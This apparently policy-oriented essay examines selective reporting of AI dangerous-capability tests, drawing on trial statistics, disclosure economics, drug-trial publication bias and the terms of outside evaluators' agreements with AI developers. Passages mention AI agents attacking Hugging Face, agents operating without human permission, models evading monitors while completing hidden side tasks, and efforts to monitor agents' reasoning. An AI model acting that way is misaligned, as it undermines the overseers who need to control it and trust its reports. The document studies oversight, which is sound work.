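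Without a registered primary outcome, someone could have chosen a much more striking headline result from the same data. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But this was one of several secondary comparisons, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Among all 153 participants, the difference wasn't quite significant (P = 0.059).

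The most quoted alternative figure is an uplift of about 1.4 times (1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62). It comes from a statistical model that combines all five tasks to estimate the effect on a typical one. Under this model, the probability of any benefit is about 86%. Hong and colleagues chose the model after seeing the results, and they label the analysis post hoc.

An exploratory result can be more informative than the planned one. The researchers designed the trial assuming that 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it would complete the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The primary result therefore can't rule out a substantial uplift, and the 1.4 estimate draws on more of the data. It would be misleading for a developer to quote only the registered result, 5.2% against 6.6%,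 as proof of safety, or for a critic to quote the exploratory 1.4 without its interval. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports both the null result and the wide uncertainty around it.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the trial's primary outcome before the results were in. The median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, and having them on record makes it hard to claim afterwards that the result was obvious. The forecasters also estimated the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once they knew the results. Asked what they would estimate if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it in a future trial, they gave a median of 0.7%. The developers' reports that Reed and colleagues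 examined had nothing comparable.

The trial covers models from mid-2025, mainly o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in its last week. Those models are now several generations old, so the result can't show that a current model gives novices no help. Hong and colleagues published their plans and analysis code, and Active Site has committed to repeating and refining the method. A repeat could test newer models against the same pass marks, which the researchers set before those models existed.

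## Requiring every result to be reported

A developer that registers its test plans can still choose which results to publish. It could register ten careful tests and publish only the three that look best. A full disclosure rule prevents this by requiring the developer to list every test when it begins, then either publish the result or state why it has not.

### A register of tests

Part of a register for an invented model might look like this:

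| Test | Started | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 50 tasks | 11 March | 6 solved (12%) |
| Hacking, simulated network | 14 March | 2 of 10 attempts completed |
| Biological weapons, expert questions | 15 March | Below threshold; a government institute holds the score |
| Laboratory trial with novices | 20 March | In progress; result due by 20 September |
| Hacking, 80 tasks | 22 March | Abandoned after 31 tasks when a server failed; 9 solved (29%) |

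If the developer published only the first row, its model would seem to be well below a 25% threshold, but the last row casts doubt on that. The server may really have failed. Even so, the partial count shows what the developer knew when it abandoned the test, and readers can ask why nobody ran it again.

The developer has to create an entry for each test before it has the result, or it could leave out tests that went badly. The rule also has to define what counts as a test. Developers can run automated tests on every new version of a model in training, and thousands of separate entries would make the important ones hard to find. One workable rule would be to require a single entry for each set of tasks, with the number of runs on each version and the range of scores.

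### What readers can infer from silence

Two economics papers, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981), model a seller who knows how good a product is and can stay silent but can't lie. Buyers in these models read silence as bad news, so sellers disclose the product's quality voluntarily.

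Suppose 100 developers have each tested a model, and their safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Readers assume that any unpublished score equals the average of all unpublished scores. If nobody publishes, that average is 50, so every developer with a score above 50 gains by publishing. The average of the remaining scores is then 25, so developers with scores above 25 publish too. This continues until every developer has published except the one with the lowest score, who gains nothing by publishing.

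Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that this reasoning fails when buyers can't tell whether the seller has any evidence. Suppose only 75 of the 100 developers have tested their models, and the untested models are equally safe on average. The 25 developers with scores below 33 can withhold them, and readers can't distinguish these developers from the 25 that have no score. The withheld scores average about 17 and the untested models would average 50, so readers assume a score of about 33 for all of them. A developer that scored 10 therefore raises its assumed score by about 23 points by not reporting.

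More generally, let q be the share of developers that have tested. A developer with a score exactly at the cut-off, t, does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t must equal the average among all silent developers:

t = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × (t/100)].

The solution is

t = 100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Share of developers that have tested | They hide scores below | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
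|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

A public list of tests lets readers distinguish the 75 developers that have tested from those that haven't. The Grossman and Milgrom reasoning then applies to those 75, and a developer that stays silent after a listed test can expect readers to assume the worst. The list also helps developers that haven't tested, because readers now assume an average score of 50 for them instead of 33.

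In practice, readers know that a large developer has tested its model, but not which tests it ran. For example, they can't tell whether OpenAI has run a randomised uplift trial since GPT-5, which is Dye's case. A single line in a register would show whether it has.

These models depend on readers noticing a missing result and drawing the right conclusion. They also depend on everyone agreeing which results are bad news. That isn't always true of AI, since a frightening hacking score can also advertise an AI system's abilities.

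### Antidepressants in journals and in the regulator's files

Medicine offers a rare chance to compare published results with a nearly complete set. To get a new drug approved, a company must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials of the drug to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives the plans before the trials begin. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them.

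| | FDA judged the trial positive | FDA judged it negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article agreed with the FDA | 37 | 3 |
| Journal article conveyed a positive result | – | 11 |
| No journal article | 1 | 22 |

A doctor who read all the journal articles would have seen 48 apparently positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The FDA judged 38 out of 74 to be positive, or 51%. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals. The study couldn't determine whether companies had failed to submit the missing articles or journals had rejected them.

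Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were reported as positive in journals. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) were reported as negative, up from 11% for the older drugs. Six were not published, and two appeared only in a combined article with a positive message.

By then, companies faced more pressure to register their trials. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the following year registrations rose by 73% in five months. In 2007 a US law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to credit these changes with a major role in the improvement, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway.

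Their list of the 30 trials gives some further support for registers. Of the 15 negative trials, all eight listed with a registry number appeared in some form, while six of the seven listed without one never appeared in a journal. However, five of those six trials tested one drug, vilazodone, and a company might register a trial only because it already plans to publish it.

Companies also hid negative results inside articles that combined several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, which reanalysed the 74 older trials, found that 23 of them had appeared only in such articles. Only 22% of these 23 had their own published result on whether the drug worked better than a placebo. A register of AI tests would therefore need a separate result for each test. Otherwise a developer could report an average over ten hacking tests and hide the one on which the model did alarmingly well.

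The published result must also be the one named in the registered plan. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which covers 105 depression trials, found that journal articles presented ten negative trials as positive by omitting unfavourable outcomes or changing which outcome counted as the main one.

### When the duty to report is a legal one

US law now requires researchers to register many trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and to post summary results within a year of collecting the main data. Many don't comply. On 30 March, the FDA (2026) sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not completed a quality check. Nearly 30% of the trials that the FDA considered "highly likely" to be required to report results had no public results, according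 to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026).

Weak enforcement probably contributes to this. The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). But by the time of the 2022 antidepressant study, the agency had left more than $5 billion in possible fines uncollected.

The legal duty to report results seems to have some effect. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a study of trials of one class of diabetes drug, found that 110 of the 124 trials covered by the law (89%) had posted results, compared with 177 of the 687 other trials that had reached the same stage (26%). The duty may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups differ in other ways. For example, trials with industry funding posted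 results about four times as often as those without.

Some researchers have also left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid posting results, according to earlier work cited in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*. A register of AI tests would therefore need a deadline for each entry, after which a test still marked "in progress" counts as a missing result. The model's release date would be a natural deadline for most tests, because later results can't inform the decision to release it.

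Exemptions leave a larger gap. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the law doesn't apply to most of the more than 500,000 studies on the US register, including first-stage drug trials. If a rule for AI exempted "exploratory" tests, a developer could call every test exploratory until one gave a convenient result.

The FDA's files are much more complete than the public register because a company must submit its trials to get a drug approved. An AI developer may not need a regulator's approval to release a model, so it could omit a test from a register of AI evaluations without readers knowing.

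### What reporting templates add

Templates help developers and evaluators describe each test fully. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for recording who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Evaluators also use it to state their assumptions, their limitations and the reasons for their choices.

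The researchers scored 20 reports on AI models from 2023 to 2025 on these nine points, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what was tested (1.25), and lowest for integrity (0.15), which includes conflicts of interest, and access and resources (0.35). The scores measure only how much a report discloses, so a report could get full marks for review by disclosing that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

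The audit card checklist includes questions about what the evaluators excluded, who will receive which findings and what the public version will leave out, but none about which other tests the developer ran. As with STREAM, a developer could therefore fill in the card perfectly for its most reassuring test and hide the others.

The full checklist in *Evaluation Cards* covers whether anyone ran the test on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, what legal or strategic constraints limited publication, and "file-drawer" risks, the danger that unwelcome results stay unpublished. Evaluators would have to answer these questions themselves, because the software that fills in the cards uses only public records.

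That software also monitors how completely people report test results. By June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 tests and 101,843 results (101,955 in the body of the paper), most of them unrelated to dangerous capabilities. It found large gaps:

| What the monitor checked | What it found |
|---|---|
| Basic settings needed to repeat the test | At least one missing for 96.5% of reported scores |
| Documentation of the test itself | Typically 10.7% complete |
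| Link to a pre-registration | None |
| Pairs of model and test with results from only one organisation | 98.2% |

For 180 pairs of model and test that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them. Some settings may be missing because the software could not collect them, rather than because the developer or evaluator withheld them.

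The last figure matters most for selective reporting, because when only one organisation has tested a model on something, nobody else's result can show that it left out a worse one. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the monitor's 5% threshold. Two organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on the same general knowledge test. A developer that can choose between set-ups with such different results has a lot of control over the score it publishes, even if it reports the chosen set-up in full.

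### Dangerous and commercially sensitive details

A full disclosure rule doesn't require developers to publish instructions for making a weapon. They can use tiered disclosure, in which a government institute or outside evaluator receives everything and the public receives a summary. The two tiers might divide the information like this:

| Public | Government institute or outside evaluator |
|---|---|
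| That the test took place, when, and for which risk | The tasks and model answers |
| The model version, and whether safeguards were on | Access to that version |
| The number of attempts and successes, or whether the model crossed the threshold | Transcripts of every attempt |
| The elicitation budget and general method | The exact prompts and tools |
| What the developer removed, and why | The removed text |

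Trade secrets can go in the right-hand column too. Staufer and colleagues note that redaction is an established way to protect sensitive information, and cite companies that remove commercial secrets from their IPO filings. If even the name of a test would reveal something dangerous, the developer could publish a hash of the description and give the description itself to the institute.

Giving a regulator every result doesn't protect other readers if the developer can choose what goes in the public summary. The FDA had the complete results of the antidepressant trials for years while doctors relied on journals that made the drugs look better than they were. The public summary can omit details of a test, but it must include every test.

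Readers also need some way to check the scoring, because a count of successes doesn't show whether a tool broke or the model refused. Developers often can't publish every transcript, and any examples they choose themselves may be unrepresentative. A random sample avoids that choice:

1. The developer numbers all the transcripts and publishes a hash of the complete set.
2. A public random number, generated afterwards, determines which transcripts to publish.
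3. The developer publishes those transcripts and marks anything it has removed.
4. If a transcript is too dangerous to publish at all, an outside evaluator reads it and publishes a judgement on the scoring.

Suppose a developer runs 250 attempts and publishes 20 at random. If a faulty tool spoiled 25 of the 250, the sample has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. But if the developer wrongly scored three successes as failures, the sample has only a 22% chance of including any of them. Three extra successes could easily take a model over a threshold, so someone should also check every attempt that came close to succeeding. A sample also can't reveal anything about runs the developer left out of the numbered set.

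### Would developers test less?

A developer that must publish every result may prefer not to test. This is a serious objection, and the earlier example supports it. With 75 of 100 developers tested and no public list, a developer that tests its model can publish a good score and hide a bad one. Testing therefore raises its expected standing with readers by about 22 points, from about 33 to about 56.

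Now suppose a public list shows which developers have tested, and developers must report every result. A developer that tests can expect a score of 50 on average, and readers also assume a score of 50 for a developer they know has not tested. The developer therefore gains nothing on average by testing, so even a small cost is a reason not to test.

Real developers have other reasons to test, since they need to know what their models can do, and customers or insurers may insist on evidence. But if a rule covers only the tests a developer chooses to run, the easiest way to comply is to run none. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral could keep publishing no dangerous capability results and still comply, if they really had run no tests.

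Drug companies can't avoid bad results by not running trials, because the FDA won't approve a drug without evidence that it works. The newer antidepressants had more trials per drug than the older ones (7.5 compared with about 6), so there is no sign that companies ran fewer trials as disclosure rules tightened. This is weak evidence, since it covers only four newer drugs and some of their trials took place before the 2007 law.

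The equivalent for AI would be to require a minimum set of tests for every frontier model before release. A developer that skipped a required test would have to apply the same safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold. In the example, readers would treat a missing score as 0 instead of 50, so testing would be worth 50 points on average. The rule would also have to specify the model version, the number of attempts and the elicitation budget, or developers could satisfy it with weak tests.

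Some tests, such as the $2,500 hacking test in the sample registration, are cheap enough to require for every release. A laboratory trial like Active Site's would be hard to repeat that often, so a regulator might require one only for models that score highly on cheaper tests.

Requiring a minimum set of tests doesn't remove the incentive to avoid optional ones, including the open-ended searches most likely to uncover a danger that nobody has thought to put on the required list. A regulator could let developers report the results of these searches confidentially and publish them later, say after six months. That would make an unwelcome discovery less damaging to the developer, but people might use the model during those months without knowing about the danger.

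## The terms on which outside evaluators test and publish

Several of the remedies so far rely on an outside evaluator who can see material that the public can't. The evaluator might hold a secret test plan, read transcripts too dangerous to publish, or confirm that a developer tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. To do this for an unreleased model, the evaluator needs the developer's permission, and the two usually first sign an agreement on what the evaluator can test, whom it can speak to and what it can publish. Any of these terms can keep an alarming result out of the published record, even if everyone keeps to the agreement and every published number is accurate.

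### Scope and access

The scope clause lists the questions, models and dates that the evaluator will cover. If it covers hacking but not biology, or the March version of a model but not the May version, the evaluator will have no results for the rest. Readers who don't know about these limits may think a reassuring report also covers biology or the May version.

The scope can also restrict the evaluator's methods. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, in which outsiders check how the developer ran its own tests, from robustness assessments, in which they use independent methods. An evaluator limited to confirmatory assessments can find mistakes in the developer's tests but will miss any capability that those tests were too weak to detect.

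In November 2026, METR accepted an agreement with OpenAI that was narrower in scope than it had proposed. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. The first phase covers only one training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this is "less expansive" than METR's proposal in a footnote quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. METR can set its own priorities within that run. An evaluator can reduce the harm from a narrow scope by publishing what the scope leaves out. Apollo Research, which signed an agreement with OpenAI at the same time, will state in its reports which questions it couldn't assess.

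Outside evaluators can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, such as its unedited reasoning, and white-box access lets evaluators examine and retrain the model itself. More access makes them less likely to miss a capability. For example, refusals can make a model's score uncertain, and evaluators can remove that uncertainty by testing a version that doesn't refuse.

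For most frontier models, only the developer can give outside evaluators access before release. METR lists 15 reports on model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, and it did 12 of them in partnership with developers. The three with no company involvement all covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, which publish weights that anyone can download.

### Contact with staff

Employees often know things that are missing from the documents an evaluator receives. Suppose a developer ran a hacking test, got an alarming score and dropped the test. An evaluator who receives only the final results won't notice the omission, but an engineer who worked on the test could mention it.

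Apollo's agreement with OpenAI makes this kind of discovery harder. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News's *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else at the company contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

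In the example, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the March test, or find a record of it elsewhere. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that it was an alarming hacking score.

Requiring confirmation is reasonable because an employee may misremember a test or know only part of what happened. But asking the company to confirm an account reveals what the evaluator has heard, and if only a few people worked on the test, the company may be able to guess who spoke.

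METR has had more freedom at Anthropic. It says in its 2025 review of one of the company's risk reports that it drew on interviews with key employees. In October 2026, METR proposed that all developers allow private staff interviews. Anthropic now tells its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times.

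### The right to publish

Some agreements require the developer's approval before an evaluator can publish. This lets a developer choose among outside results as easily as among its own. Suppose five evaluators each run a different 50-task hacking test on a model whose true success rate is 30%. If the developer approves only the report with the lowest score, the published figure will average about 22%, even if all five evaluators worked independently and reported their results honestly.

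Developers can also publish outside findings themselves. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that it reports such findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". That leaves OpenAI to decide which findings are relevant.

An agreement may also allow the evaluator to publish only part of its work. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two organisations had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

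Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

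Anthropic announced its arrangements with outside evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first. That tier has the weakest right to publish, although SecureBio is working on one of the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous report.

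### Redactions

Even an evaluator with the right to publish usually has to let the developer redact some information. A redaction can remove a result, or it can remove only the evidence for a conclusion, so that readers have to take the evaluator's word for it.

The right to disclose redactions matters for the same reason as a public list of tests. Without it, readers can't distinguish an evaluator that had nothing to remove from one that had to remove its most alarming finding. With it, the evaluator can publish a redaction statement saying whether withheld material mattered to its conclusions.

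METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI in the summer of 2026 gave them no independent right to disclose redactions. METR did say afterwards that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. The evaluators said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

METR had better terms at Anthropic that autumn, and they led to an unusually frank statement about redactions. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

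Comparing a company's private and public accounts can show what readers are missing. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public claim was accurate if the estimate was right, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2.

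Redactions can also limit checking within the evaluator's own organisation. In an earlier exercise at Anthropic, an outside tester wrote a 26-page report. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic received the full report, but only some METR staff saw even a redacted version.

### Leaving without a trace

Finally, a result can be lost if the developer withdraws. From February to March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents inside these companies might operate without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report. But according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information.

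Suppose ten developers join a pilot that lets them leave silently, and the evaluator finds serious problems at four. If two of those four leave, the report will cover eight developers and show serious problems at two, a rate of 25% instead of the 40% the evaluator found. In METR's pilot, all four named companies stayed to the end. Because any exit would have been silent, readers can't tell whether other companies joined and left.

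The possibility of losing access can also influence what an evaluator writes. Evaluators depend on developers for computing resources too, and sometimes for funding. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Leaving out such claims only when they are unflattering is a form of selective reporting, although leaving out all weak and irrelevant claims would be ordinary editing. METR said it stood by its conclusions despite these pressures, and it deserves credit for disclosing them.

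### Four agreements compared

| | METR with four developers | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | February to March 2026 | July to August 2026 | Announced 15 October 2026 | Announced 16 November 2026 |
| **Subject** | Whether internal agents could operate without permission | Monitoring of internal agents | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine human control |
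| **Access** | Most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and non-public information | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Agreed models, data and periods; approved staff |
| **Public report** | Yes, without company approval | Broad summary only | Yes, with no company veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
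| **Company can redact** | Any non-public information about itself | Sensitive information | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
| **Evaluator can disclose redactions** | Yes | Not independently | Yes, and can publicly question them | Yes, and can explain their effect |

METR's publication terms with Anthropic improved, but there is no steady trend across the industry. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood was more restrictive than the terms of the pilot earlier that year, in which OpenAI also took part.

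OpenAI announced agreements with three other organisations on the same day as its agreement with Apollo. METR is examining the training run described above and has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring as well. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

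Several of these engagements assess alignment or monitoring rather than dangerous capabilities. METR's four-company pilot included capability as one part of a wider assessment, and its October work at Anthropic concerned the ability to speed up AI research. None of the four agreements in the table is mainly about biological weapons or hacking by outsiders. The same clauses could appear in an agreement to test for those capabilities, where developers would have stronger security reasons to redact.

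### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

A right to question redactions is more useful if the evaluator has a standard for judging them. METR applied four criteria to Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage human efforts or institutions. METR received the full text, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* gives these judgements:

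| Criterion | Question | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification | Were the stated reasons right? | Mostly. Anthropic labelled four as intellectual property, but one of those was only commercially sensitive. The fifth, labelled as public safety, also concerned operational security |
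| Balance | Did Anthropic's reasons outweigh the public interest in transparency? | Yes for all five, though Anthropic could publish part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Did the redactions matter to METR's disagreements with the report? | The redacted information had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

The fourth criterion matters most for selective reporting, but its wording is narrow. An evaluator might agree with a developer's claim only because of secret evidence, and redacting that evidence would matter even though the two did not disagree. METR dealt with this by also stating how much the redacted material had influenced its conclusions overall.

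The criteria apply only to text that the developer wrote and then removed, not to information that never appeared in the report. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report, but did not judge whether Anthropic should have published each piece of information it shared privately. Some of that information affected how a reader would interpret published results. For example, Anthropic told METR about methodological problems with a test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and said the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. The public learned this because METR included it in its review.

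METR also reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. This time, METR had no specific redactions to assess, but the section relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had not published in full. METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether leaving out this evidence was appropriate. A developer could therefore avoid scrutiny of what it withholds by summarising secret evidence instead of including it and redacting it.

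Outside access still let METR find an error in that section. Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also judged that the survey was too small and its questions too imprecise to reveal much about the overall risk. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. Readers would not have known that METR considered the published evidence inadequate if they had been told only that it "agreed".

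### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Individual evaluators have little bargaining power if a developer can choose a more accommodating one. Common minimum terms would make that harder. On 18 September 2026 more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside developers with access to their internal systems. It sets out five conditions:

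1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and make no payment that depends on the findings.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Companies use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with company employees.
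3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board. Companies can redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, through a process with a time limit.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies don't punish evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
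5. **Access.** Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees doing similar work, including private conversations with relevant staff. The exceptions protect sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

These conditions would rule out several of the terms described above. A company couldn't require evaluators to get its approval before publishing or stop them from disclosing limits on their access, and it would have to let them talk privately with relevant staff. Even METR's agreement with Anthropic doesn't meet the fifth condition, because Anthropic excludes model architecture and legally privileged information.

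The third condition leaves more room for secrecy. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's autumn assessment to protect information that might help competitors, and it could argue that it had a critical intellectual property interest in doing so. A developer could therefore meet the condition and still withhold most of the evidence that mattered. METR's balancing test would add some protection, since it weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the public's interest in knowing. None of the five conditions specifically covers a developer that withdraws before publication.

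The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of how to turn such conditions into defined terms. It lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio among the early adopters. Adoption doesn't guarantee that every result will be published, because the Forum's example for METR is the four-company pilot with the silent exit. The signatories call for further work to standardise and enforce such conditions. They include staff from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who would benefit from better terms, although all signed in a personal capacity.

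### OpenAI's promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. When OpenAI announced the four engagements in November, critics said it had not kept this promise.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She argued in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz added that none of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though he welcomed the choice of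 evaluators and thought their work worthwhile.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they can use an established process to get the company to confirm what they learn informally. OpenAI also described the access as deep. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it listed access to model versions from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. The company presented the work as part of its commitments under a White House accord, whereas that month's critics had based their complaint on Altman's earlier promise.

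OpenAI also has a reasonable concern about trade secrets, because someone who works inside several competing developers could carry information between them. That could justify withholding a new model's design, but it is a weaker reason to restrict conversations about which safety tests the company ran and what the results were.

The critics are right that these terms are not equivalent to an employee's access, since an ordinary employee can talk to a colleague about work without a company representative's involvement. But an evaluator can sometimes answer a narrow question well without such broad access, so it is more useful to ask whether the limits prevent it from answering the question it set out to answer. In Apollo's case, they may. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot,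 potentially leaving Apollo unable to determine whether models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect this.

Apollo can at least tell the public about OpenAI's restrictions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. If Apollo can't reach a conclusion, readers should be able to find out whether the restrictions were the reason.

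### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the software company Hugging Face. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had allowed to examine internal records of the attack.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The Journal reported that the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with that researcher. An early company statement, quoted in thezvi's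 *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said that an investigation had confirmed the mishandling of information.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he believed he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he had never shared the company's intellectual property, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify reducing its work with METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluation, and it announced further work with METR the following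 month.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Disappearing messages could indicate an attempt to hide a leak, but people also use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI hasn't publicly specified what information it believes the researchers shared. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it can't do its work "without a high degree of trust", which fits either account.

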